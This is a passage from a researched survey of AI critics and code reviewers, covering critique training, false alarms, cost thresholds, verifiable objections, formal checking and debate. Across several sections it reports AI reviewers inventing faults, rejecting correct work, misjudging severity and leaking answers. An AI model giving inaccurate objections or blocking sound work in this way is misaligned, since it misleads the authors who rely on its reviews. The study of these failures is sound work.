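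A developer can test whether an objection named the right step by letting the solver change only that step and whatever depends on it. A solver told that Pythagoras' theorem fails for rectangles would then have to replace step 3, which is correct, and couldn't earn the objection credit by rewriting the whole solution. None of the three papers restricted revisions this way.

Later work judges the critique as well as testing the revision. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) keeps a critique for training only if the revision is correct and the critique passes a check for relevance and usefulness. This check would remove a critique such as "Check your work", but whether it would catch a plausible false objection depends on the model doing the checking. Meta-verifiers have the same problem. *ProCrit* (2026), which trains a critic for sarcasm detection, discourages generic comments by giving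 no credit for feedback that brings no visible improvement.

### Teaching a critic to take one step or one flaw at a time

Supervised training can specify the form of a critique, which a repair reward leaves unspecified. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had a 72-billion-parameter model examine a solution one step at a time, then examine each step again, either by a different method or by looking for mistakes in its first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second judgments matched the human labels from PRM800K. Among the steps they kept, the first critique had missed 14% of the incorrect steps but wrongly rejected only 3% of the correct ones.

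Training on about 4,500 merged critiques raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average error-location score across six test sets from 34.1 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for naming the first wrong step raised the score further, to 67.1 with human labels and 63.5 with automatic ones. The automatic labels came from a kind of repair test in which a model tried repeatedly to finish the solution from each step, and the researchers marked the first step after which every attempt failed.

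The researchers also noticed that another critic, a distilled DeepSeek model, often continued past the first error and worked out the answer. They reported its results separately because its critiques leaked answers to the solver. On a set of MATH problems, a small solver scored 74.0% before revision, 77.2% after revising with DeepCritic's critiques, and 80.0% with the DeepSeek model's.

DeepCritic's reward depends only on the step number, and the paper's opening example shows the risk. The problem asks for the smallest perfect square that is the sum of four consecutive positive even integers. If the first is x and the sum is y², then 4x + 12 = y², and step 2 of the solution concludes that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The critic rejects this as too strong and says y only has to be even. But the claim is true, because x is even and so y²/4 = x + 3 is odd. That makes y twice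 an odd number, so y − 2 and y + 2 are both multiples of 4. The solution left out this argument, so a reviewer could fairly have reported a justification gap. An author who adopted the critic's weaker condition might try y = 4, get x = 1, and answer 16, which is the sum of four odd numbers, instead of the correct answer, 36.

*Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds critiques from units that each describe a single flaw. A unit records the flaw's location, description and severity, the criterion the flaw violates, and a suggested revision. This format, called MultiCritique, is the closest in this section to a scoped objection. It has fields for the target and the fault, and severity is a rough substitute for the effect on the conclusion, but it has no field for what the reviewer accepts.

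Four models critiqued each answer independently, and GPT-4 sorted the units by quality, discarded or corrected the bad ones and merged the rest. For reinforcement learning, the researchers paired better critiques with worse ones. To check each pair, four small models each revised the answer eight times per critique, and the pair stayed in the data only if the better critique led to better revisions on average. Using several models makes the check less dependent on any one of them. But because the revisions tested whole critiques, a critique that identified four real flaws and invented a fifth could still win its comparison. Generating a separate revision for each unit would show which objections helped.

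The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 75.7 on one benchmark, close to GPT-4's 78.8. Reinforcement learning added 0.5 points to that score and 6.3 points to the model's score on a second benchmark.

### A critic that favors coverage

A critique can also train the solver directly, without a revision. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method called on-policy self-distillation. A model attempts a problem, and a copy of it that is also given the reference solution estimates how likely each word of the attempt is. Training then lowers the probability of words that the copy rates as less likely than the original model did. In principle this should correct the attempt where it goes wrong, but the paper reports that the gap between the two estimates was hardly larger at errors than elsewhere.

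They got a better signal when a critic with the same reference solution first wrote a critique, which they then gave to the copy. Each objection in the critique consists of a short quotation from the attempt and a reason. On logic puzzles, the full critique moved probability away from the words after the error by 0.62 standard deviations, measured against ordinary variation in the same attempt. The reason alone moved it by 0.47 and the quotation alone by 0.16. When a larger model reread the attempts, the quotation alone, which showed where the error was but not how to correct it, made the mistaken words more likely.

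As a control that the repair papers lack, the researchers in this study repeated every measurement with a critique of a different problem and subtracted the result, which removes any effect of merely having a critique in view. They also came close to confining a revision to the named step. Olmo-3-32B-Think resumed its failed attempts from the sentence that its own critique had flagged, with the critique in view. On 19 problems that it had failed to solve in eight tries, it succeeded 9.3% of the time, compared with 4.3% when it resumed from a fixed point with only a cue to correct the reasoning. The two conditions differ in both starting point and advice, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the flagged location and how much from the critique's reason. The critic had also seen the reference solution, so its critique may have leaked part of the answer.

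The critic's instructions include the line "coverage matters more than precision" and call for every plausible location, up to five. This is hard to reconcile with a later instruction to list only errors that are certain. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, handled this badly. In one critique it listed five "errors", described each as correct, and then wrote the reference answer.

Favoring coverage is reasonable for this purpose because the critic sees only attempts with wrong final answers, which nearly always contain an error to find. If the critic misses that error, it leaves nothing to learn from. A mistaken objection does limited damage, since the extra training signal applies only to the quoted sentence and the 50 tokens (roughly, words) after it. In a small training experiment, adding critiques to ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 50.9% to 56.4% on puzzles larger than those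 used in training.

To get a reliable list of errors for these measurements, the same researchers gave another model the opposite instruction: "one certain error is worth more than several doubtful ones." Trębacz and colleagues reasoned that precision also matters more for human readers. If an author receives five possible errors and only one is real, four fifths of the checking is wasted. If the proof is sound, all of the checking is wasted, and a critic trained only on failed attempts has had no practice at reporting that a proof is sound.

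## Nitpicks, invented faults and misjudged severity

An unnecessary objection can be false, or it can be true but given the wrong importance. The earlier proof that 6 divides n³ − n for every integer n can illustrate both kinds. A reviewer that disputes the factorization in step 1, which is correct, has invented a fault. A reviewer that complains that step 2 does not prove that one of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3 is right, but for nearly every reader this is a nitpick. A reviewer that correctly reports that step 3 is false but says the proof is beyond repair has misjudged the severity of a real error that is easy to fix.

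A reviewer can also underrate an error. In the similar proof that 12 divides n³ − n, the theorem is false and the proof goes wrong at step 3. If a reviewer called step 3 a slip of wording, the author would still believe the theorem.

Checking whether objections are true catches the invented faults, but a nitpick passes the check. Developers therefore need to measure the two problems separately.

### Why most objections can be false

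Suppose an argument has 100 steps, of which 5 are wrong, and a critic flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the sound ones. On average it raises 0.8 × 5 = 4 correct objections and 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 false ones. Its precision, the share of its objections that are correct, is therefore about 30%, even though it judges 90% of the sound steps correctly.

| Critic | Wrong steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Precision |
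|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Flags every wrong step | 5 | 9.5 | 34% |
| Flags 5% of sound steps | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Flags 1% of sound steps | 4 | 0.95 | 81% |

Finding every real fault would hardly improve the precision, because the false alarms come from the 95 sound steps. The critic has to flag far fewer of those.

The problem is worse when the whole argument is sound. The original critic would then raise ten objections on average, all of them false. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept all 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. A critic that flagged only 1% of sound steps would still object to something in 63% of such arguments. A verifier that rejects an argument over any step it doubts will therefore reject many sound ones, as Kong and colleagues found when verifiers rejected valid proofs over conventional omissions.

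### Asking for a reason can produce more false alarms

The wording of a request can make a model object to sound work. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a program should do and a program that was either correct or contained a known bug. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only whether the program matched the description. Another also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

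On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, 58.5% when also asked to explain, and 73.2% when asked to explain and supply a fix. From the first prompt to the third, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. It also caught four buggy programs that it had previously accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejection rate rose less, from 26.2% to 36.0%, and one small open model rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain.

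The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the models probably did not find these supposed faults while writing their explanations. Instead, a request for a fix may suggest to them that something needs fixing. This is a problem for anyone who wants scoped objections, because a scoped objection has to state a reason. These models are old, though, and some current reviewers that have to state their findings raise far fewer false alarms.

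Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In 48.2%, the model said the program's logic was wrong, often without giving a testable counterexample. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement the model had made up, 13.2% on a nonexistent boundary mistake, such as confusing "less than" with "at most", and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about speed or style were comparatively rare. The longest prompt told models to ignore indentation and missing type labels, which may have suppressed some nitpicks, but most of these rejections rested on invented faults.

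### CriticGPT and the length of a critique

OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4, was an early attempt to control this problem through training. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues noticed that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

To train the critic, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented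 bugs, and how helpful it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and the critic was trained with reinforcement learning to get high predicted ratings.

This procedure makes it easier to reward a critic for finding the inserted bug than to penalize it for inventing a fault. The rater already has a description of the bug, but may have to investigate an obscure extra complaint to check it. To compensate, raters were told to prefer accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. This seems to have worked, since reinforcement learning alone produced a more cautious critic than the ordinary ChatGPT. On naturally occurring bugs, its objections were more precise, but it could miss more of the serious problems.

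The researchers then added a search that could make critiques longer without retraining the critic:

1. A program makes the critic start by quoting a passage from the code, and samples four ways of continuing.
2. The reward model scores the four critiques, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the critic quote another passage in each of these two, again sampling four continuations of each.
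4. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques. The program chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique quotes two passages and scores 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.4. If the length modifier adds 0.1 per quoted passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. If it adds 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long critique wins. The researchers tried four settings, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five quoted passages. The standard version of CriticGPT used the setting that averaged four. Critiques produced at higher settings covered more of the real problems but also made more spurious claims.

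The search makes every critique begin by singling out a passage, which is a drawback when the code is sound. The method suits work already known to be faulty. McAleese and colleagues also did not know which setting would be best for training other models. Finding out would have required repeating the whole training process at each setting, which was too expensive.

Raters preferred model-written critiques to those of human contractors more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. For naturally occurring bugs, the paper's abstract reports a 63% preference over human critiques, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports the same figure for the preference over ChatGPT's critiques. In another test, people re-examined answers that a first rater had called flawless but in which CriticGPT reported a problem. In 24% of cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered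 the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. But the two percentages come from different kinds of samples, because the critic had selected the answers in the first group.

CriticGPT still invented bugs and raised nitpicks much more often than people did. The best compromise was to have a contractor edit its draft, often by deleting comments and less often by adding new ones. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. OpenAI acknowledged that invented problems sometimes led trainers to label answers wrongly.

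### How OpenAI judges its deployed code reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall in the code reviewer that OpenAI described in December 2025, because programmers are free to ignore it and have to be convinced it is useful. Instructions can shift the balance, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

Better information can improve both precision and recall. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run the code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved the results again.

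OpenAI measures false alarms by having experienced software engineers read comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the engineers judged both correctness and importance, so their ratings can distinguish invented faults from nitpicks. Correctness is hard even for experts to judge in code they didn't write, and it can be hard in their own code too. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said she at first thought several comments on her own code were wrong, and she needed an hour of close study to see that the reviewer was right. Quick ratings may therefore count some correct objections as false alarms.

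The other measure is how programmers respond to the comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code. Its comments on changes written by people do so 53% of the time. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive, but people who react may not be typical of those who read them.

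These figures are only a rough guide to precision. A programmer may postpone fixing a real bug, or accept a harmless suggestion because that takes less time than disputing it. The lower figure for AI-written code could mean that the comments on it are worse, or that people are less careful with code they did not write.

### Setting the threshold from the costs

Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment, from which one can work out how confident a reviewer should be before making it. Let p be the probability that the objection is correct, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it, and F the further damage done by a false alarm. The expected benefit is

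p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

This is positive when

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

In a hypothetical example, checking an objection takes the author 10 minutes, and a false one does harm equivalent to another 20 minutes through unnecessary changes and lost trust. The threshold for raising an objection then depends on how much time the author saves by learning of a real fault.

| Fault | Minutes saved if real | Confidence needed |
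|---|---|---|
| Typo in a comment | 5 | Never worth raising |
| Bug that later testing would catch | 40 | 50% |
| Bug that would reach users | 280 | 10% |
| Serious security hole | 3,000 | 1% |

The typo is not worth reporting even at 100% confidence, because checking the report takes more time than the correction saves. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about a typo in a personal research notebook. The formula penalizes both nitpicks, which have low S, and invented faults, which have low p.

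The same calculation can also favor recall. With these figures, someone looking for a security hole should accept 99 false alarms for each real hole if they can't tell in advance which are real. The 13.5 objections that the critic raised to the 100-step argument would take a reader 135 minutes to check, and the false alarms among them would do another 190 minutes of damage, for a total of 325. The review would waste a net 165 minutes if finding each of the four real faults was worth 40 minutes, but save a net 795 if each was worth 280.

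However, a positive total does not mean every objection was worth making. The threshold applies to each objection separately, so a reviewer that can tell its strong objections from its weak ones should drop those that fall below it. The reviewer also has to estimate severity correctly. If it mistakes the typo for a security hole, it will apply the 1% threshold and report the typo on almost no evidence, and if it makes the opposite mistake, it will leave out a security hole even when it is certain the flaw is real.

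The harm from each kind of error also depends on how people use the reviews. False alarms do more harm when they lead a programmer to ignore the next comment, which may be correct. Missed faults do more harm when people treat a review without objections as proof that the code is safe, which Trębacz said had already begun to happen.

### What developers do with AI objections

Independent studies of AI code review show many unnecessary objections of both kinds. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, and developers' replies to them. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues, and rejected 56.3%.

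Of the 17,500 rejected comments, 43.3% reported a problem that did not exist. Another 42.0% were valid but unwanted, because the developer had chosen a trade-off on purpose or preferred a different style. The rest repeated a known point or went beyond the purpose of the change. False alarms and valid but unwanted comments each made up about 24% of all comments with replies. Even if the reviewer raised no false alarms, developers would still often reject its comments.

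CodeRabbit raised a false alarm about a "critical" endless loop in code that loads pages of results. The developer explained that the server determines whether there is another page, so the loop would stop. In another case, the tool made a valid but unwanted suggestion to add error handling to a function, and the developer replied that none was intended in a prototype. The tool lacked information about the system in the first case and about the developer's plans in the second.

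The study has a large selection effect, since developers replied to fewer than one in ten of CodeRabbit's comments and may be more likely to reply when they disagree. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies into categories. A developer who dismissed an objection may also have been wrong, as Trębacz nearly was. The data end in September 2025, when the accepted share had been growing by about half a percentage point a month and invalid suggestions had become a smaller part of the rejections.

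AI reviewers look better when measured by how often a comment's discussion is marked as resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that project members did this for 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by Codex. But a person can mark a discussion as resolved without changing anything, or fix a bug without marking the discussion. The researchers read 470 unresolved discussions and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them. In 112 the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect.

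*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a much lower rate of false alarms for Anthropic's own reviewer. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The figure omits incorrect findings that nobody marked, as well as nitpicks, which are correct but minor. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Review* (2026), the share of changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic adopted the tool.

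The reviewer's design may explain some of the difference. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and the system checks their findings before reporting any. Suppose a second check confirms 90% of real faults and 20% of invented ones. It would reduce the 13.5 objections in the earlier example to 3.6 correct ones and 1.9 false ones, raising precision from 30% to 65% and lowering recall from 80% to 72%. The gain would be smaller if the second check tended to make the same mistakes as the first pass.

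Many rejected comments depend on a team's own preferences, so teams have begun to write those preferences down. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 55% of developers gave their AI reviewers instructions specific to a project or team. The most commonly reported problem was incomplete AI comments, which 54% encountered at least half the time.

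### A reviewer with few false alarms

A reviewer that raises few false alarms can still miss many faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 proposed fixes to Django, a framework for building websites. All the fixes had passed an ordinary set of tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The researchers prompted the models to reject a fix only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to put remarks on style, security or speed in a separate feedback field.

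Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 2 of the 35 correct fixes at every level of effort. It accepted 37 of the 55 wrong ones at low effort and 25 at high effort, so it caught 12 more wrong fixes without raising any more false alarms. A reviewer therefore does not always have to give up precision to gain recall. The separate field for feedback may have helped, because a model could mention a small complaint without rejecting the work.

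How much a rejection should be trusted depends on how much of the work is faulty. The researchers estimate that about one in six Django fixes that pass the ordinary tests is wrong. At that rate, about 66% of the high-effort rejections would be justified. But the test included only 35 correct fixes, so the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The justified share would then be 87% at the low end of that range and 37% at the high end.

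Some of the apparent misses may also have been sound judgments. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the failed test seems to check something the original request might not require. When the models rejected a wrong fix, they usually named the defect the failed test exposed. However, that assessment came from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, two of the three models under review, and no person checked it.

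### Real faults with the wrong weight

Some developers now treat a finding's severity as separate from its correctness. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes an interface that labels findings "Important" or "Nit", so a programmer can read the first group and skip the second. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a reviewer that looks for security flaws and, where it can, tests them in an isolated copy of the system. During its trial period, OpenAI cut the rate of findings with exaggerated severity by more than 90% and the rate of false positives by more than 50%. The same work evidently affected the two rates differently, which is a good reason to count them separately. OpenAI gives only the reductions, so it is unclear how many exaggerated findings remain.

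Severity is harder to judge in research mathematics, where a small gap in the text can hide most of the difficulty. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one instance of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticizes it, over repeated rounds. They entered it in the second FirstProof challenge, where expert referees judged AI-written solutions to ten research problems. The referees found six of its solutions correct or in need of only minor revisions.

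The critic had rejected one of those six, the solution to problem 3, at every stage. It was instructed to look for "*any* issues which could affect the mathematical validity" and to approve only a complete and rigorous solution. The referees could accept a proof and ask for small changes, but the critic had to end its report with "true" or "false", and it had to answer "false" even for violations of formatting rules such as the page limit. The verdict alone doesn't show whether the critic invented faults, found the same small ones as the referees and had no way to call them small, or objected to the formatting.

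A strict critic makes sense in this system because a mistaken approval ends the search and sends out a false proof, while an unnecessary rejection leads to another round of work. On problem 10, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts approved the solution seven times, and each time a fresh copy that hadn't seen those drafts rejected it. The referees agreed with the fresh copies that the solution was incomplete. In a separate trial on researchers' open problems, none of the 21 outputs that experts reviewed presented a false proof as a solution to the stated problem, although two solved an easier version of the problem.

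Despite strict instructions, the critic made the opposite mistake on problem 8 and approved a solution that the referees rejected because it depended on a technical claim that neither the proof nor its cited sources established. Schmitt and colleagues later gave the solution to GPT-5.5-Pro again, in stages. Given only the solution, the model partly identified the weak point but recommended minor revisions. After seeing a human solution, it recognized that the missing part was substantial and recommended major revisions. After reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved.

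This is a single case, and the model may have been deferring to the experts by the end. But its first review gave the author the wrong advice even though it pointed to roughly the right place, which would have earned at least partial credit for error localization. The human solution showed how much work it takes to fill the gap, which the first review had missed. A reviewer could learn some of this by trying to write the missing argument before calling a gap minor, which on problem 8 would have meant proving the central claim.

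## Objections that a weaker judge can check

On problem 8, the experts knew enough to correct the model's review. Many people who receive a review know less than the reviewer, so they need objections that are easier to check than to find. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of comparing language models that relies on such objections.

### A claim with a witness

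In this method, a critique is a claim about an answer with a witness. A verifier with limited time or computation examines the witness and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". The verifier must never uphold an invalid witness, but it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem or follow the whole answer.

For the earlier claim that 12 divides n³ − n for every integer n, the witness could be n = 2, which gives 6. The verifier could uphold the critique with that one calculation, even if the proof ran to 50 pages.

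An upheld critique shows that the answer contains an error. If no critique is upheld, Marro and colleagues call the answer critique-resilient, but a stronger critic could still find an error that the earlier critics missed.

A critic can claim that the answer is incorrect, that the question is ill-posed, or that the answer is obscure. A claim of incorrectness includes a witness to the error, such as a counterexample or a contradiction. A question is ill-posed if it is defective, for instance because it has two readings with different answers. An answer is obscure if the verifier can't check it within its budget because important steps are missing or unexplained, and the witness is a list of those gaps. Allowing obscurity claims stops a model from protecting a bad answer by making it unreadable.

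Eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics and answered one another's questions. The model that wrote a question then acted as critic, accepting or objecting to each answer. After an optional debate between the two models, a panel of the other models judged the objection, and people with advanced degrees decided the cases on which the panel was not unanimous. Critics accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. Of those objections, 593 (96%) succeeded.

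Under the rules, a critique must give the right reason as well as the right verdict. If an answer is wrong but the critic misdiagnoses the error, for example by calling a proof circular when it omits a case, the critique fails. It also fails if it raises only minor points of notation. A critique that combines a real fault with an invented one still succeeds, so the rules don't penalize the critic for adding the invented one.

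One published critique has nearly all the parts of a scoped objection. The critic accepted the first two parts of a three-part answer but pointed out that the third gave the wrong formula for the trace norm, a measure of an operator's size. For an operator whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, but the answer's formula gives √(3² + 4²) = 5. A verifier can confirm the error from a textbook definition without judging the rest of the answer.

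Marro and colleagues also tested whether weak models could replace the human adjudicators. The rankings hardly changed, even with GPT-3.5 in that role. But people had decided only 44 of the disputes about answers, so replacing them could not have changed the rankings much. GPT-3.5 also misjudged the critique about the trace norm, marking the critic as wrong and then explaining that the critique was valid.

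In a separate check, a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged 15.7% of GPT-3.5's answers correct but agreed with 95.3% of GPT-3.5's verdicts on critiques. If those critiques resembled the ones in the main experiment, where 96% succeeded, a model that upheld every critique would have scored about as well. The comparison needs more false critiques to show whether weak models can tell good objections from bad ones.

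Some errors also escaped every critic. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 found 160 in which the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. The contradiction rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included a GPT-3.5 answer, and at most 0.4% when both answers came from the four strongest models.

Narrowing a question can help even when the judge is no weaker than the author. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* reports that models often write proofs containing faulty inferences that they reject when checking them in isolation.

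### What a proof assistant can and cannot locate

In mathematics, the most reliable verifier is a proof assistant such as Lean. A proof in Lean is a series of commands. Each command changes the proof state, which lists the available assumptions and the remaining goal. When a command fails, Lean reports the line and the proof state at that point. This locates the failure exactly, but it shows only that the command did not work. The claim on that line may be true and need a different argument.

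Most proofs are written in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into Lean before it can check them, and a failed translation doesn't mean the proof is wrong. Failed translations led the LeanPRM study to label sound proofs as wrong. A successful translation can also mislead. In the earlier proof that 6 divides n³ − n, step 3 says that exactly one of three consecutive integers is even, which is false. If a model uses Lean to prove only the theorem, Lean may accept a different proof that doesn't include step 3. If the model translates step 3 as "at least one is even", Lean will accept the step because the translation has corrected the mistake.

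Wang and colleagues designed FaithSieve to avoid both problems. It looks for the first error in a proof as follows:

1. A language model splits each step of the proof into smaller moves, ideally with one inference each. Its instructions forbid it to correct anything, and tell it to keep decisive words such as "only" and "all".
2. The model arranges the moves in a tree, recording the assumptions and the goal before and after each one.
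3. It rates how suspicious each move is. FaithSieve picks the earliest suspicious one and includes up to six moves before it.
4. The model turns each selected move into an explicit statement to check, such as "given these assumptions, this equation follows".
5. A calculator checks pure arithmetic. For other statements, the model writes a Lean version and repairs it until Lean can read it. A separate check then compares the meaning of the two versions, and the model revises the Lean version if they differ.
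6. The model tries to prove the Lean statement if the move seemed sound, or its negation if the move seemed wrong. The result is "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive".
7. FaithSieve combines the results and reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, the model decides from everything collected so far.

A failed translation counts as inconclusive, as does a proof search that runs out of time. For step 3, the model would have to translate the false claim as written and then prove its negation. The author would get a counterexample that Lean has checked.

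In one published example, a solution derived a = 4/3 from the equations 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14. Lean confirmed that this does not follow. The paper's commentary then gives the correct value as 4/5, which is also wrong. Adding twice the second equation to the first gives 30a = 48, so a = 8/5. This second error does not affect the formal objection, which is only that a is not 4/3.

### What FaithSieve gained from smaller claims

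Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 AI-written proofs of olympiad-style problems, using GPT-5.4 as the language model. The table compares FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 reading each proof once and naming the first error directly. The last row is calculated from their published totals.

| | Direct judging | FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs accepted (of 153) | 120 | 139 |
| Flawed proofs rejected (of 197) | 189 | 189 |
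| First error correctly located (of 197) | 133 | 146 |

Exact accuracy, which requires the right step as well as the right verdict, rose from 72.3% to 81.4%. More than half of the improvement came from sound proofs that FaithSieve no longer rejected. It caught no more flawed proofs than before, but it located the error in 13 more of them. On 200 university-level proofs, exact accuracy rose from 75.0% to 84.5%.

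They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered and repeated the tests with Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model. The table gives exact accuracy, in percent, on the olympiad set.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Small moves, reviewed in words only | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Full system | 81.4 | 74.0 |
| Full system without the small moves | 60.9 | 62.3 |
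| Full system with the check on meaning loosened or removed | 70.9 | 70.9 |

The second row is the best evidence here that narrowing helps a weaker judge. Qwen3.5-9B came within about a point of GPT-5.4's whole-proof score when it judged one small move at a time. GPT-5.4 gained little from the smaller moves alone and needed the formal evidence to improve. The effect may depend on the subject, since the full system raised the small model's score by 20.3 points on the olympiad set but only 8.5 on the university set.

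Without a strict check on meaning, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than when it judged directly. That check is still unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and found 20 that did not match the original claim, 13 of which the check had accepted. Some had added an assumption or weakened the conclusion, and others were trivially true. The first stage, which splits the steps, also failed to preserve the original first error in 7 of 50 proofs that experts audited.

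With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as direct judging. To test whether the extra computation alone could explain the gain, Wang and colleagues gave direct judging a similar amount of computation, using Qwen3.5-9B on 200 problems from BIG-Bench Mistake. A vote among 241 direct judgments scored 51.0%, while FaithSieve scored 61.0%.

An author who receives a report from such a system should also get the Lean statement in readable form. Checking whether a one-line statement matches a sentence in their own proof is much easier than checking the proof, and it would expose many of the mistranslations that the automatic check misses.

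### Refuting an answer and refuting its derivation

A reviewer's confidence gives a reader nothing to check. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, had language models solve geometry problems and GPT-5.4 criticize the results. In one test, GPT-5.4 saw the problem, the premises and a proposed numerical answer, but not the reasoning behind it. Of the answers it rejected with high confidence, 78.4% were wrong and the rest, about a fifth, were correct.

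A critic that sees only a numerical answer has to solve the problem again to judge it, and a person who gets only "wrong, high confidence" from the critic has to do the same.

In a separate test by Yue and Qu, GPT-5.4 read whole derivations and had to name the first invalid step. Of the 195 derivations that ended in the correct answer, it rejected 181, supported 12 and was uncertain about two. GPT-5.4 was objecting to the derivations, and many of them do seem to have been bad. The small model that wrote them often assumed relations that had not been established, such as two lines being parallel, or applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. Using these rejections to judge answers would throw out 93% of the correct ones.

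In Pollock's terms, these objections undercut the argument without rebutting its conclusion. They are also much easier to check. If the critic says that nothing in the premises makes two lines parallel, a reader can look through the premises and the earlier steps.

People reviewed 20 of the critic's verdicts on derivations with correct answers and agreed with all of them. But only eight were rejections, so the share of justified rejections could plausibly be as low as two thirds. The review also did not measure whether the critic had named the right step. About 12% of the critic's rejections concerned facts that the written premises do not fully settle, such as the order of points on a circle, and some of the rejected steps may have been sound.

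### Ten questions to find one step

A critic may not be able to give short, checkable evidence of a flaw right away. If another party defends the work, the two can narrow their disagreement to a small claim.

Suppose Alice and Bob run the same 1,024-step computation from the same starting point and get different results. A judge who has time to check only one step asks both for the state after step 512. If their answers match, the dispute must arise in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of the disputed half and repeats this until only one step is in dispute, then checks that step.

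If Bob goes wrong at step 700, the judge asks about steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699. After these ten questions, the judge knows that Alice and Bob agree on the state after step 699 but disagree on the state after step 700. The judge then carries out step 700 to see who is right. A computation of about a million steps would take only 20 questions.

This settles the result only if at least one of the two computed it correctly. If both are wrong, the judge will catch one of them and may believe the other. When they agree about the state after step 512, they remove the first half from the dispute without anyone having checked it.

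The procedure comes from research on outsourced computing. *Practical Delegation of Computation Using Multiple Servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a client that sends the same job to several servers and acts as a referee if their answers differ. The servers commit to their intermediate states with short cryptographic fingerprints, which prevent them from changing those states during questioning and save the client from downloading each state in full. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

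*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using the same idea to supervise AI. Two models argue for different answers in short statements, and a person judges which one gave the more truthful and useful information. Each debater can narrow the dispute by attacking the weakest part of the other's argument, then the weakest part of the reply, rather than by halving a computation. This continues until the dispute reaches something the judge can check.

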